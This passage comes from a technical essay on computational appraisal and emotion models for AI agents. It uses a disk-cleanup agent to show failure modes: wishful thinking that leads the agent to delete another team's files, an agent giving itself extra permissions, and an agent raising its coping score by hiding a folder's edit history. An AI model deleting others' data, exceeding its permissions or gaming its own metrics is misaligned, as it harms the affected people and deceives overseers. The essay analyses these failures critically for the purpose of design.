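| Report the loss (−4) | −0.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Report the loss (−4) or run the script again (−10) | −0.96 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 3 |
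| Report the loss (−4) or restore a backup (5) | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.425 | 4.5 |

With a backup, the new estimate is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, only 1.5 below the original 6. The update shrinks to −0.15 and the event seems almost neutral, because the formula already assumes that the agent will restore the files. Conduciveness therefore includes some of what Scherer's model assigns to coping potential. This overlap makes sense when an agent is choosing what to do, but a designer who then adds credit for the agent's power would count the backup twice.

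Whether the update assumes the best next action also depends on the learning method. Broekens explains his theory with SARSA, which uses the action the agent actually takes next. If a SARSA agent ran the script again, its update would be 0.1 × (−9 − 6) = −1.5, and conduciveness would fall to zero. Q-learning gives 0.02 in the same situation, whichever action the agent takes next.

Zhang and colleagues turn the four numbers into emotions with a support vector machine, a standard program that learns to sort examples into categories. They train it on artificial examples made from Scherer's table of typical appraisal patterns. Rage, for instance, combines high suddenness, high goal relevance, strong obstruction and high power. The program can't learn from words such as "high," so they draw random numbers close to 1 for "high," close to 0 for "low," and anywhere between 0 and 1 where the table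 leaves an appraisal open. They use the probability the program assigns to each emotion as that emotion's predicted intensity.

The learning agent computes the appraisals, and Scherer's theory links them to emotions. An AI agent that only needs to weigh situations could use the four appraisals directly and ignore the emotion labels.

### Two appraisals from one number

Goal relevance and conduciveness are both calculated from Δ. When Δ is between −1 and 1, relevance is twice the distance of conduciveness from the neutral 0.5, so it adds no information once conduciveness is known. All the profiles that Zhang and colleagues report follow this rule. Happiness, for example, has a conduciveness of 0.83 and a relevance of 0.67, which fits, allowing for rounding.

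Scherer's table requires combinations that this scheme can't produce. In the table, anxiety and irritation have strong obstruction but only medium relevance, as when something clearly gets in the way of a moderately important goal. In the model, strong obstruction always comes with maximum relevance, so both emotions get a relevance of 1.

As a result, some emotions are impossible to tell apart. The model gives sadness and anxiety the same profile (suddenness 0.2, relevance 1, conduciveness 0 and power 0). Fear and despair differ only in suddenness, at 0.80 and 0.81. These overlaps didn't affect the experiments, because no test included both emotions from either pair as options.

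A single number also hides conflicts between goals, as expected utility does in Dr. Tom's decision about morphine. If a deletion turns out 5 points better than expected for the deadline and 5 points worse than expected for another team's files, the TD error is zero and the event counts as irrelevant. A reinforcement learning agent could avoid this by learning a separate value for each goal and appraising each one before adding them up.

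Using Δ instead of the TD error also makes an event's conduciveness depend on the learning rate, which determines how quickly the agent updates its learned values. For the loss without a backup, a learning rate of 0.01 gives a conduciveness of 0.452, which is close to neutral, while a rate of 0.5 gives zero, the worst possible score. Engineers often lower the learning rate during training, so the agent would treat the same accident as less and less important. Using the raw TD error would solve this, but the designer would still have to choose a scale. With limits of −1 and 1, every error below −1 gets a score of zero, whether the agent has lost one folder or the whole disk.

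### Power without better prospects

The second row of the table shows a flaw in the measure of power. Running the script again is worse than reporting the loss, so having that option gives the agent no way to improve its situation. Yet power rises from 0 to 3, because the new option lowers the worst value more than it lowers the average.

The agent does have more influence in a sense, since it can now make things worse or refrain from doing so. Zhang and colleagues describe power as the ability to choose between useful and non-useful actions, and the formula reflects the fact that this choice makes a difference. But being able to make things worse doesn't help an agent cope, and an agent that treated this measure as a sign of safety would feel more secure when it had many harmful actions available.

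The measure also depends on how the designer lists the actions. If reporting has a value of −4 and restoring the backup has a value of 5, power is 4.5. Listing two equivalent ways of restoring the backup raises the average to 2 and power to 6, though the agent can't achieve anything new. Comparing the best action with what would happen if the agent did nothing would avoid both problems. Other models of coping potential measure more directly whether the agent can prevent or repair the harm.

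### The expected disaster

A fully expected disaster produces no TD error, which is the most serious problem for an agent that has to weigh harm. Suppose the nightly cleanup always destroys another team's files, for a reward of −30, and the episode ends there. An agent that starts with a value of zero and a learning rate of 0.1 updates that value by −3 on the first night. By the thirty-first night, the update has shrunk to about −0.13, and it continues toward zero even though the cleanup destroys just as many files as before.

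Once the agent has fully learned the cost, suddenness and goal relevance are zero and conduciveness is 0.5. These match the model's values for boredom, except for power. If an engineer used goal relevance to decide when the agent should alert a person, the alerts would stop while the damage continued.

The agent still takes the harm into account, because the learned value of the cleanup is −30 and it will choose a better action if it has one. The failure affects only appraisals based solely on the change in value. Broekens intended the theory to explain why emotions fade, so this is partly a strength in a model of human feeling, though Parr and colleagues' results suggest that expected outcomes still affect people. An AI agent would do better to use the learned values to weigh its options and TD errors to notice that its expectations were wrong.

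TD errors can persist when outcomes vary by chance. If the cleanup destroys files on one night in five, the agent learns to expect the average loss of 6, but still gets a TD error of −24 on each bad night and 6 on each good one. A rare disaster therefore continues to count as relevant, unlike one that happens every night.

Zhang and colleagues had to work around this fading in two of their own examples. In their sadness story, Jim has played an online game for years and knows that it will soon shut down. The matching decision problem adds the penalty for the shutdown only in the last ten training sessions. In the happiness example, a farmer's automated irrigation system gives a larger reward during the last five training trials. If the penalty and the larger reward had been there from the start, the agent would already have come to expect much of the loss or gain.

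### Testing the model with stories

Zhang and colleagues wrote 11 short stories about people using technology, each meant to evoke one emotion. They built an MDP for each story, trained an agent on it, and appraised one important moment. In the fear story, Tom is taking an online exam that he needs for his dream university when his internet connection seems to fail, and he doesn't know how to fix it. In the MDP, the agent usually reaches a state with a reward of 10, but one time in five it enters a problem state whose only action leads to a penalty of 10. The problem therefore scores 0.8 for suddenness, 1 for relevance, 0 for conduciveness to the agent's goal and 0 for the agent's power over it.

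In the first experiment, 42 people read seven of the stories and rated how strongly the main character would feel each of seven emotions. The model's predictions accounted for 65 percent of the variation in the average ratings (R² = 0.65). Participants gave happiness, joy and pride high ratings in every story meant to evoke any one of them, and did much the same with fear, sadness and shame. Much of the pattern therefore depended on whether the story was good or bad for the character, which a model can predict with little appraisal theory.

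The second experiment used the same stories but asked 30 new participants to choose the most prominent emotion. At the end, they also matched the seven stories to the seven emotions, using each emotion once. R² rose to 0.92.

The third experiment tested finer distinctions with four stories about an online exam that goes wrong. The stories differed mainly in whether the problem came suddenly and whether the student knew the system.

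| | The system is slow from the start | The exam suddenly ends |
|---|---|---|
| New student, one available action | Anxiety | Despair |
| Experienced student, two available actions | Irritation | Rage |

R² was 0.29 for free ratings and 0.62 when participants had to assign a different emotion to each story. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low R² for free ratings to the small differences between the ratings, since all four stories seemed unpleasant in similar ways. They report 29 participants in one place, but they also list 26 women and 8 men, which adds up to 34, the number in their summary table.

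These results show that the formulas can reproduce Scherer's patterns in small, carefully chosen problems. They are weaker evidence that the formulas capture how people appraise events, because Zhang and colleagues built both the stories and the decision problems to fit the theory. For example, they gave the experienced student more power by adding a second action to the MDP. The agent learned the values of the two actions, but it didn't infer from the story that the student had more options.

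The classifier also used some information from the participants. To avoid fitting the emotion ratings directly, Zhang and colleagues adjusted one setting so that the classifier's confidence in the intended emotion matched how often people identified that emotion, which was 40 percent in the first experiment and 87 percent in the second. Even so, a lookup table that assigned each story its intended emotion with the same confidence would probably also score well in the second experiment. The study didn't compare the model with such a table.

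The exam stories also differ in more than suddenness and power. In the rage story, David has reported the same fault several times and the school has failed to fix it, so readers have someone to blame. In the despair story, Frank may have ended the exam himself and lost a whole semester's work, while David can retake his later. Readers could use these details to identify the emotions, but the model has no variables for blame or broken norms. A stronger test would change one fact at a time and have someone who doesn't know the intended emotion build the decision problem.

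In a follow-up study, *Emotionally Aligned?*, Hota, Zhang and Jokinen gave the same stories and questions to language models and compared the answers with the original human data. They tested four open models on every task, and GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 only on the exam stories.

| Task | R² of the appraisal model | R² of the language models |
|---|---|---|
| Rate seven emotions | 0.65 | 0.60 to 0.68 |
| Choose one of the seven | 0.92 | 0.00 to 0.70 |
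| Rate four negative emotions | 0.29 | 0.18 to 0.61 |
| Choose one of the four | 0.62 | 0.00 to 0.55 |

The language models did about as well as the appraisal model at rating the seven emotions, and some did better at rating the four negative ones. They did worse at choosing a single emotion. GPT-4o had the best score for rating the negative emotions (0.61) and one of the worst for choosing among them (0.00). Hota and colleagues conclude that language models would benefit from an explicit model of appraisal. But the language models had to interpret the stories themselves, while the appraisal model received decision problems for which people had already done the interpreting. The language models are also old, so the table is weak evidence of how current ones would score.

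### Later models

The 2023 model appraises a single moment. In *Simulating Emotions With an Integrated Computational Model of Appraisal and Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Hilpert and colleagues (2024) extended it to emotions that develop during an interactive task. They report that the extended model predicted happiness, boredom and irritation in experiments with human participants.

Other researchers use more information than a single TD error. In *A generic self-learning emotional framework for machines*, an agent records sequences of recent rewards and predicted future rewards. A neural network compresses these sequences and groups similar ones, and people can then match the groups to familiar emotions. Since the sequences include the level of predicted reward as well as its changes, a steadily bad situation could in principle look different from a steadily good one, even though the TD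 error would be zero in both.

*Emotion in an active inference model of human driving* (2026) defines valence, or how good or bad a feeling is, as actual value minus expected value, which is close to a TD error. It measures arousal separately, as the entropy of the driver's beliefs about the current situation. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when many possibilities seem equally likely. With such a measure, a disk agent could register that it doesn't know who owns a folder, even if the expected value of deleting it hasn't changed. EMA can't represent this uncertainty directly.

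*A Transdiagnostic Space of Disorder-Like Phenotypes in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Prasad, 2026) also computes appraisals, but without using learned values. It calculates six for an agent that moves around a grid and uses some of them to change the agent's rewards. Goal relevance and goal congruence depend on the agent's distance from its goal, and coping potential is the share of threats outside its field of view. A familiar threat therefore still lowers coping potential whenever the agent can see it. But the agent can raise its coping potential by turning away from a pool of lava, even though doing so makes it no safer.

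Prasad's measures also overlap. Certainty and novelty both come from the agent's action probabilities, and both rise when the agent strongly prefers one action. A routine choice can therefore score high on novelty. Designers of such measures should check that they can vary independently.

Hilpert, Szűcs and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Broekens, give the most direct answer to the problem of expected disasters in *A Computational Implementation of a Goal-Directed Theory of Affect*. They object that researchers often label numerical error signals as feelings without enough psychological grounding, and they include Broekens's 2018 theory among the models of this kind. Their alternative adds together two quantities. The first is the gap between the current state and the goal, multiplied by the goal's importance. It is negative until the agent reaches the goal, then becomes positive.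 The second is the expected utility of the best available action, which is the chance that the action will close the gap, multiplied by the goal's importance.

In one of their simulations, an agent wants to roll a six. Its gap is 5 and the goal has an importance of 1, so its affect starts at −5. When it learns that it can throw a die, the one-in-six chance of success raises its affect to −4.83. If it rolls a six, the gap closes and its affect rises to 1.

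In another simulation, the agent walks down a corridor and has a 10 percent chance of falling into a trap at each step. If it knows the odds, its expectation of success rises from 0.59 with five steps to go to 0.9 with one step left. Falling into the trap reduces that expectation to zero, which lowers the agent's affect even in a version of the task where the trap is no farther from the goal than any other part of the corridor.

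This approach avoids two faults of the 2023 model. The gap doesn't depend on what the agent expected, so a disk agent that loses another team's files every night would register the loss every night. And because only the best action counts, adding a worse one doesn't make the agent appear better able to cope. The model can also compute a gap for each goal and add the gaps together, although the simulations use only one goal.

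The balance between the two parts is still arbitrary. In the corridor, the gap ranges from 0 to 5, while the expected utility of acting ranges from 0 to 1. Where the agent can sense its progress, moving one step closer to the goal raises its affect by 1, but raising its chance of success from 59 to 90 percent adds only 0.31. Hilpert and colleagues acknowledge that the gap dominates for this reason, and they haven't yet compared the results with human feelings. They also set the probabilities in advance, so their agent doesn't yet learn from experience, which was the main reason for using reinforcement learning.

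## Judging control and choosing how to cope

Once an EMA agent has found a threat, its response depends largely on what could still change the outcome. EMA's controllability variable measures whether the agent's own actions could change it, and its changeability variable measures whether anything else could, such as another person's action or luck.

### Controllability and changeability

Gratch and Marsella's program searches its plan for actions that would prevent or undo the harm, and takes the highest probability of success among them as the controllability score. Suppose the disk agent could copy the other team's folder to another server, which works with probability 0.9, or recover deleted files with a repair tool, which works with probability 0.3. The controllability of losing the files is then 0.9. Adding a worse option doesn't raise this score, though it can raise the one given by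 the power formula for learning agents.

In the pigeon simulation, controllability rises once the agent has backed away, because a blow with the umbrella then has an 80 percent chance of stopping the bird.

Taking the highest probability is simple, but it doesn't account for combining remedies or for side effects. If two independent remedies each work half the time, an agent that can try both would succeed in 75 percent of cases, yet the score stays at 0.5. Shutting down the whole server would certainly prevent the deletion, so controllability would be 1, even though everyone else would lose their work.

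A bigger problem is that the search covers only actions already in the plan. An agent that hasn't yet thought of making a backup will get a low score, and a low score can lead it to drop a goal. The planner then stops looking for ways to achieve that goal, as Gratch and Marsella note, so it can miss the action that would have raised the score.

Controllability also works poorly for harm that the agent itself would cause. The definition counts only actions, so a harm that the agent could avoid by leaving the folder alone may look uncontrollable unless the designer lists leaving it alone as an action. EMA's planner can still drop its intention to delete the folder, but the score that guides the choice of strategy doesn't reflect this.

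Changeability is the probability that the outcome will change without the agent's help. If another job is likely to finish at five o'clock and free enough space, the disk shortage is highly changeable. This makes waiting attractive, but the 2004 version of EMA doesn't appraise urgency, so its rule for waiting doesn't consider whether the job will free the space before the six o'clock deadline.

Several strategies may suit the same threat. Marsella and Gratch use the two scores to choose among them:

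- If control is high, the agent makes a plan, seeks information or recruits help.
- If control is low or moderate but changeability is high, it waits.
- If both are low, it revises its own beliefs, desires or intentions.

### Four families of coping strategy

EMA copes by finding the beliefs, goals or plans that made it appraise a situation as bad, then changing one of them. Gratch and Marsella, in *Evaluating the modeling and use of emotion in virtual humans*, give the example of someone whose friend moves away, which threatens the goal of having company. That person could join a club, care less about company, or change their mind about who was to blame.

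Marsella and Gratch describe 12 strategies and group them by what they change.

| What changes | Strategies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Seek information, suppress information | The actor turns toward an unexplained sound |
| Beliefs | Shift responsibility, wishful thinking | Dr. Tom lowers his estimate of the chance that morphine will hasten the boy's death |
| Desires | Distancing, positive reinterpretation | Dr. Tom gives more weight to relieving the boy's pain |
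| Intentions | Plan, get help, make amends, procrastinate, resign, avoid | The actor plans to hit the bird |

The disk agent could use strategies from several of these families:

| Response | EMA's strategy | When EMA favors it | Effect on the risk to the files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the owner if the team needs the folder | Seek information | High control and an uncertain or unexpected state | Shows whether deletion is safe |
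| Back up the folder first | Planning | Medium or high control | Makes a loss easier to repair |
| Wait for another job to free space | Procrastination | Low or moderate control and high changeability | No risk while the agent waits |
| Abandon the cleanup | Resignation | Low control | Removes the risk, but the job may fail |
| Decide that the folder is probably unused | Wishful thinking | Low control | None |

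In EMA, an agent prefers to seek information when its control is high, which makes sense if it only wants information it can act on. But an agent may have little control because it doesn't yet know its options. For example, if it hasn't checked whether a backup exists, its low control is a reason to check.

The value of asking the owner follows from the earlier numbers. Deletion has an expected benefit of 0.48 and an expected harm of 0.60, so its net value is −0.12. If the agent has no other way to free space and no more information, its best choice is to leave the folder alone, which has a value of zero. If the owner answers reliably, the agent can delete the folder in the 40 percent of cases where nobody needs it. This plan is worth 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.192, so asking is worthwhile if the delay does less harm than that. EMA's rule doesn't include this comparison.

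### How wishful thinking changes the decision

Wishful thinking lowers the estimated probability of a bad outcome or raises that of a good one. If the disk agent lowers its estimate of the probability of data loss from 0.6 to 0.2, its fear falls from 0.60 to 0.20, but the files are in as much danger as before.

The lower estimate also changes what the agent does. Deletion now appears to have an expected value of 0.48 − 0.20 = 0.28, so the agent goes ahead, although the true value is −0.12. Asking the owner also seems less useful, because the apparent gain from a reliable answer falls from 0.192 to 0.104. If waiting for the answer lowers the expected value by 0.15, an agent with the accurate estimate would ask first, while the wishful agent would delete the folder immediately.

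Dr. Tom's case shows how EMA produces this kind of error. After the mother approves the morphine, the program sets the probability that it will hasten the boy's death at 90 percent. Dr. Tom copes through denial, which lowers this estimate and reduces his fear and anger, even though nothing about the drug or the patient has changed. Gratch and Marsella note that denial can also affect planning, because the planner may not deal with a threat that now seems unlikely.

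To keep an agent from wishing away important beliefs, EMA changes them only in small steps and reverses the changes if evidence contradicts them. This helps when the evidence arrives before the agent acts. But if each step lowers the disk agent's estimate by 0.05, the estimate falls to 0.45 after three steps. Fear is then weaker than hope, which is still at 0.48, and deletion appears to have a slightly positive value. The agent may then delete the folder, and it could receive no contrary evidence until the other team complains.

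Other coping strategies can keep the agent from seeing that evidence. An agent with little control is more likely to suppress information as well as to think wishfully, so it can adopt a comforting belief and then stop checking it. Gratch and Marsella describe a similar pattern in people, who may protect a changed belief by avoiding anyone likely to disagree.

They argue that such distortions can help people by reducing stress, extending life and strengthening relationships, but a cleanup agent gains none of these benefits.

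### What the repairs cost

One repair is to separate evidence from affect by giving the agent a probability that only observations and sound inferences could change and a priority that coping could lower. After doing everything it could about a threat, the agent could turn to other work without concluding that the threat had gone away. The designer would have to record the reason for every change in probability and decide when the agent should return to a threat, and the agent would be a less faithful model of a person.

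An agent can make the same mistake by changing its desires instead of its beliefs. If the disk agent copes by distancing itself and cares only a third as much about the other team's files, fear again falls to 0.20 and deletion again appears to be worth 0.28. Similarly, positive reinterpretation could lead Dr. Tom to give morphine that he would otherwise withhold. A safe design would have to stop coping from changing utilities as well as beliefs. But then the agent couldn't scale back a hopeless goal by itself, and a person would have to do it.

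A stricter fix would allow only strategies that act on the problem, seek information or withdraw. The disk agent could make a backup, ask the owner, wait or give up, but it couldn't reduce its fear just by changing its mind. This would lead to more interruptions and missed deadlines. If the owner is on leave and there is no room for a backup, the agent has to wait or give up, even though there is a 40 percent chance that nobody needs the folder.

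Such an agent must also be able to proceed while some fear remains. If the chance of loss really were 0.1, deletion would be worth 0.38, so abandoning the cleanup because of the remaining risk would be a mistake. Withdrawal can also be unsafe. For example, stopping halfway through moving a database could do more damage than finishing. Some ways of acting on the problem are harmful too, such as an agent giving itself extra permissions to delete more files. An agent restricted to certain types of strategy must therefore still judge each action.

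Engineers can also test for wishful thinking directly by giving an agent the same evidence about a folder several times and changing only the importance of the deadline. The agent's estimate of the chance of losing needed files should stay the same. If it falls as the deadline becomes more important, the agent's goals are influencing its beliefs. The test works even if the agent has no model of emotion, as long as engineers can read its estimate.

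### Coping potential as threats out of view

EMA can compute controllability because its designer has listed the available actions and their effects. A learning agent may not have such a list. Prasad's grid agent instead uses the share of known threats outside its 7-by-7-square view.

During training, Prasad uses this measure of coping potential to distort the agent's rewards by subtracting a penalty at each step. To produce behavior resembling anxiety, Prasad makes the penalty grow as coping potential falls, and for behavior resembling mania, as it rises. The weight of the penalty ranges from 0.01 to 0.3.

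The anxiety experiment gives the agent a choice between two equally distant goals. The more valuable one lies behind a corridor lined with lava. The other can be reached safely but is worth 15 percent as much. The mania results below come from LavaGap, a grid with a narrow passage past lava.

| Penalty weight | Anxiety: share choosing the risky goal | Mania: death rate in LavaGap |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.73 | 0.00 |
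| 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.00 |
| 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.26 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The baseline of 0.73 comes from a standard agent that doesn't compute appraisals. An agent that computed them but received no penalty chose the risky goal 53 percent of the time. That agent is a better comparison for the anxiety results, and using it makes the effect of the smallest penalty uncertain. The drop to zero at the largest penalty is still clear. The agents also kept reaching a goal, so they were avoiding the lava rather than failing the task.

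Prasad also checked whether any penalty of the same size would have this effect. In three variations, the penalty used shuffled appraisals, random numbers or a different appraisal. Agents always avoided the risky route with the correct appraisal, but at most 20 percent of the time with the substitutes. The penalty therefore has to track the threats in view. But this doesn't show that the agent is responding to a loss of control, because a penalty described as "lava in view" would produce the same behavior.

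Removing the penalty didn't reliably end the avoidance. After further training without it, agents chose the risky goal only 20 percent of the time on average. That average and its margin of error are consistent with a full recovery in one of five runs. The agents that didn't recover had learned to take the safe route, so they never discovered that the lava corridor no longer carried a penalty. Rewarding them for reaching the feared route failed for the same reason. Prasad then penalized the safe route and gradually removed that penalty, which raised the share choosing the risky goal to 93 percent. Correcting a faulty appraisal after training may therefore not correct the behavior it produced.

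The mania results are harder to interpret. The death rate reached 100 percent in two other grids but stayed at zero in the grid with two goals, whatever the penalty. Prasad describes the agents as seeking threats, but they may also have been ending the task early, because dying stops the penalties. At the highest weight, each step with no lava in view subtracts 0.3 from the reward, so four such steps subtract more than a goal worth 1 adds.

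Another of Prasad's results fits this explanation. The deaths stopped when the agents gave much less weight to future rewards and penalties. Prasad suggests that short-sighted agents won't make the several moves needed to reach the lava, but such agents also gain less from avoiding future penalties. The test with altered appraisals doesn't settle the question, because in LavaGap it compared distances from the lava, which barely vary in such a narrow space. A better test would give agents a constant penalty at each step, equal to the original average, and count the deaths.

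Threat visibility is a poor measure of control. Seeing lava often makes it easier to avoid, and the score also depends on distant threats. If the agent sees one of two known pools of lava, its coping potential is 0.5. Adding eight pools on the far side of the grid raises it to 0.9, even though the nearby danger has not changed and the grid as a whole is more dangerous.

*CPM-MultiAgent* (2026) uses language models to simulate patients in medical conversations. It has a model rate the patient's ability to influence an event, resources for responding to it, and ability to adapt if it can't be changed. Resources include knowledge, energy, authority and help from others. Authority would matter for the disk agent, which may be technically able to move another team's folder without having permission. But these ratings are only high, medium or low, and they depend on the language model's judgment.

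A more direct measure of a learning agent's control would be how much its best alternative reduces the chance of harm compared with carrying on. If lava lies ahead and the agent can turn away, control is 1, because carrying on means certain death and turning is safe. If every move leads into lava, control is 0. A score based on threats in view could be the same in both situations. The agent would need to learn what its actions do, and errors in that knowledge would produce errors in its estimate of control.

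The disk agent would need the same kind of knowledge. If it scored its coping potential by the share of known risks that are out of view, it could raise that score by closing the folder's edit history.

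## Norm compatibility, blame and guilt

Relevance, conduciveness and coping potential depend on the agent's goals and on what can still change. Norm compatibility also requires a standard and an act or event to compare with it. If something has gone wrong, the agent may also have to work out who is responsible.

The standard can be the agent's own or someone else's, and Scherer's model checks the two separately. Suppose the disk agent has its own standard of never destroying anything it can't restore, while company policy forbids deleting another team's files without permission. Deleting another team's backed-up folder without asking satisfies the agent's standard but breaks the company's. Deleting one of the agent's own folders that has no backup does the reverse. A single score for norm compatibility wouldn't show whether the agent needs permission or a backup.

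### Harm without wrongdoing

The OCC model separates standards from goals. Disapproving of one's own action produces shame, and disapproving of someone else's produces reproach. If the action also has an undesirable result, shame combines with distress to form remorse, and reproach combines with distress to form anger.

This separation matters because harm and wrongdoing often occur without each other. If another program fills the disk with files it has permission to store, the disk agent has a problem but no reason to blame that program. EMA's short rule for anger depends only on who caused the harm and whether the harm is controllable, so it could produce anger here. An agent can also break a rule without doing any damage, for example by deleting a worthless folder without permission.

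OCC does not specify how to judge whether an action is praiseworthy, so ALMA uses hand-written labels and FLAME uses standards learned from experience. Learned standards depend on the feedback an agent receives, so an agent managing a disk that was praised only for freeing space could come to approve of deleting other people's files.

### Working out who is to blame

Mao and Gratch (2012), in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, compute blame from four judgments that people commonly make: who caused the outcome, whether they intended it, whether they knew it would happen, and whether anyone coerced them. The program uses a plan that lists who performs each action and who has authority over it. It then proceeds as follows:

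1. It starts with whoever performed the action that caused the outcome.
2. If someone in authority coerced that performer into causing the outcome, it transfers responsibility to the authority. It repeats this step up the chain of command until it finds no more coercion.
3. It assigns a high degree of responsibility if the responsible party intended the outcome, a low degree if they didn't, and a medium degree if the evidence is unclear.
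4. It multiplies the degree of responsibility by the utility of the outcome to get the intensity of blame or credit.

Much of the evidence comes from conversation. In the military training simulation that also used EMA, a lieutenant orders a sergeant to send two squads to help another unit. The sergeant warns that this will split their forces and suggests sending one. The lieutenant insists, and the sergeant passes the order to a squad leader. The program assigns responsibility first to the squad leader, then to the sergeant, and finally to the lieutenant. Because the lieutenant rejected an option that would have kept the forces together, the program infers that the lieutenant intended to split them. This may be unfair, because the lieutenant may just have wanted to send more help, and the plan records only whether the other unit gets support, not how much.

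An order can also leave several ways to carry it out, and the authority then coerces only the effects that all of those ways share. If an engineer tells the disk agent to free some space, and the agent deletes the folder when it could have compressed its own logs, the agent is responsible for the loss. If the agent suggests compressing the logs but the engineer insists on deleting the folder, the engineer is responsible.

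Mao and Gratch tested these inferences on 48 people with four versions of a story about a company whose new program harms the environment. The model's answers about knowledge, intention and coercion agreed substantially with the participants' (an average kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). They also rated blame from 1 to 6.

| Version of the story | Blame for the chairman | Blame for the vice president |
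|---|---|---|
| Neither foresees the harm | 3.00 | 3.73 |
| The chairman hears about the harm and orders the program anyway | 5.63 | 3.77 |
| The vice president also proposes a harmless alternative, but the chairman insists | 5.63 | 3.23 |
| The chairman lets the vice president choose, and she picks the harmful program | 4.13 | 5.20 |

The model picks the person with the higher rating in every version, but its degrees of responsibility are less convincing. In the second version, the chairman only wants profit, so the model treats the environmental harm as an unintended side effect, which by its own rule makes his responsibility low. Twenty of the 30 people who read this version agreed that he didn't intend the harm, yet the average blame was close to the maximum. Even if the other ten all gave him a 6, these 20 must have averaged about 5.4.

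People heavily blame someone who foresaw and accepted the harm they caused, but in Mao and Gratch's algorithm, foreknowledge matters only as evidence of intention. This is a serious gap for AI agents, because an agent that destroys files to meet a deadline rarely aims to destroy them. A designer who adopts the algorithm should let foreknowledge raise the degree of responsibility even when the agent did not intend the harm.

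A second experiment compared the model with simpler rules, using four stories about a firing squad. In one, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner without knowing which of them has the only live bullets. Of 27 participants, 19 blamed all ten. The model matched the most common answer in three stories and partly matched it in the fourth. The rule of blaming whoever physically caused the death produced only one partial match, and the rule of blaming the highest authority produced two full matches.

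Mao and Gratch also compared their model with one by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, which matched one story. In that model, an act's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that act. Each winning voter has a responsibility of 1/6 in an 11–0 election and 1 in a 6–5 election. The model leaves out intention and coercion, but its fractions could be useful when many agents contribute to one harm, such as filling a shared disk.

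Applying Mao and Gratch's rules to an AI agent creates another problem. The rules treat accepting a superior's order without having shown any willingness as evidence of coercion. An obedient assistant that never expresses a preference could therefore pass the blame for almost every specific order to whoever gave it. But of the 30 people who read the second version of the company story, eight thought the chairman hadn't coerced the vice president, and four of them cited her immediate agreement. By their standard, an agent that knows about a risk and says nothing should share the blame.

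People may not judge AI systems exactly as they judge a vice president. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) study this by asking people about causality, blame and foreseeability in chains of events that include an AI system.

Blame also can't replace a check for norm violations. Mao and Gratch's formula multiplies responsibility by the utility of an outcome, so a deliberate violation that has no good or bad outcome gets no blame. The model leaves out excuses and justifications, such as the need to delete a folder to stop a virus from spreading.

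### Anger, guilt or sadness

The same loss can lead to different emotions depending on who is responsible for it. Suppose another team's files disappear and the disk agent counts the loss as bad.

| How the files disappeared | Who is responsible | Emotion | Useful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The disk failed | Nobody | Sadness | Tell the owner and look for another copy |
| Another agent deleted them without permission | The other agent | Anger | Report it and prevent further deletions |
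| The disk agent deleted them when it could have compressed its logs | The disk agent | Guilt | Admit it and restore the files |
| The disk agent objected, but an engineer insisted | The engineer | Anger | Report the loss and ask for different instructions |

The responses differ because they address different causes. But an agent should sometimes help even when it isn't to blame. In the last case, the disk agent may be the only one that knows where the backup is, so it should help restore the files.

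To know that it has harmed someone, an agent has to consider the event from their point of view. Gratch and Marsella propose that the agent reuse its appraisal program, substituting the other agent's presumed beliefs and preferences for its own. They note that people who think they have hurt someone may try to make amends even without evidence that the other person sees it that way. The disk agent could similarly restore the files before anyone complains.

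### A robot that accumulates guilt

Guilt can also limit what an agent does next. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, Arkin adopts a psychological definition of guilt as a response to breaking moral rules, especially when this harms others. His "ethical adaptor" is meant to make a robot less likely to repeat the action that produced the guilt. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* (Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, 2016) describes how the adaptor works in a simulated military drone.

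After each strike, the drone compares the actual damage with the damage it predicted. If the actual damage is greater by more than a set margin, the program adds guilt according to this formula:

guilt = a × (Σ σₖβₖ + τ − θ)

Here βₖ is the amount of each type of harm and σₖ is its weight. The term τ comes from the human operator, and θ is a threshold that the designer sets for the robot. The factor *a* reduces guilt on important missions. It is 1 for low-priority missions, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high.

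In the simulation, the drone predicts no civilian harm and drops a bomb, which kills two noncombatants and badly damages a building. On a medium-priority mission, the guilt is 0.75 × (2 × 1 + 1 × 50 + 1 × 25) = 57.75, and τ and θ don't affect the result. This exceeds the limit for bombs, so the program disables them. The drone then attacks another target with missiles and kills more noncombatants than it predicted. Its guilt reaches the maximum of 100 and it loses all its weapons, though it can still do reconnaissance. Guilt never falls during a mission, so the weapons stay off until an operator overrides the program or people review what happened.

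The simulation shows that the mechanism works as designed, but not that it would save lives. Arkin and colleagues chose all the numbers arbitrarily for a proof of concept. The guilt from the first strike didn't prevent the second, which killed more people.

The weights also produce strange results. The two deaths themselves add only 1.5 points, while underestimating the noncombatant casualties adds 37.5 and the damage to the building adds 18.75. If the drone had predicted the damage correctly, its self-assessment would have added no guilt, much as an expected disaster produces no TD error. A separate program does check the predicted damage before the drone fires, however. The same strike would produce only 38.5 points on a high-priority mission, so the drone could do more damage on more important missions before losing its weapons.

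Gradually removing permissions could still be useful elsewhere. After destroying files that someone needed, the disk agent could lose permission to delete permanently, and after another mistake, permission to move other people's files. A counter with several limits would be enough, without any model of emotion. But the agent would also need to find out why it had made the mistake. Arkin and colleagues planned a review step that could turn the causes of guilt into new prohibitions, but they hadn't built it.

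### Cost, constraint or reason to ask

A designer can encode a norm as a penalty that the agent weighs against its goals, as a constraint on what it may do, or as an appraisal that leads it to ask a question or repair damage. These methods differ most when the agent doesn't know whether the norm applies.

Suppose company policy forbids deleting another team's files without permission, and the disk agent estimates a 0.3 chance that the folder belongs to another team that needs it. As in the first disk example, meeting the deadline is worth 10, a backup reduces the expected loss to 0.6, and breaking the rule carries a penalty of 15.

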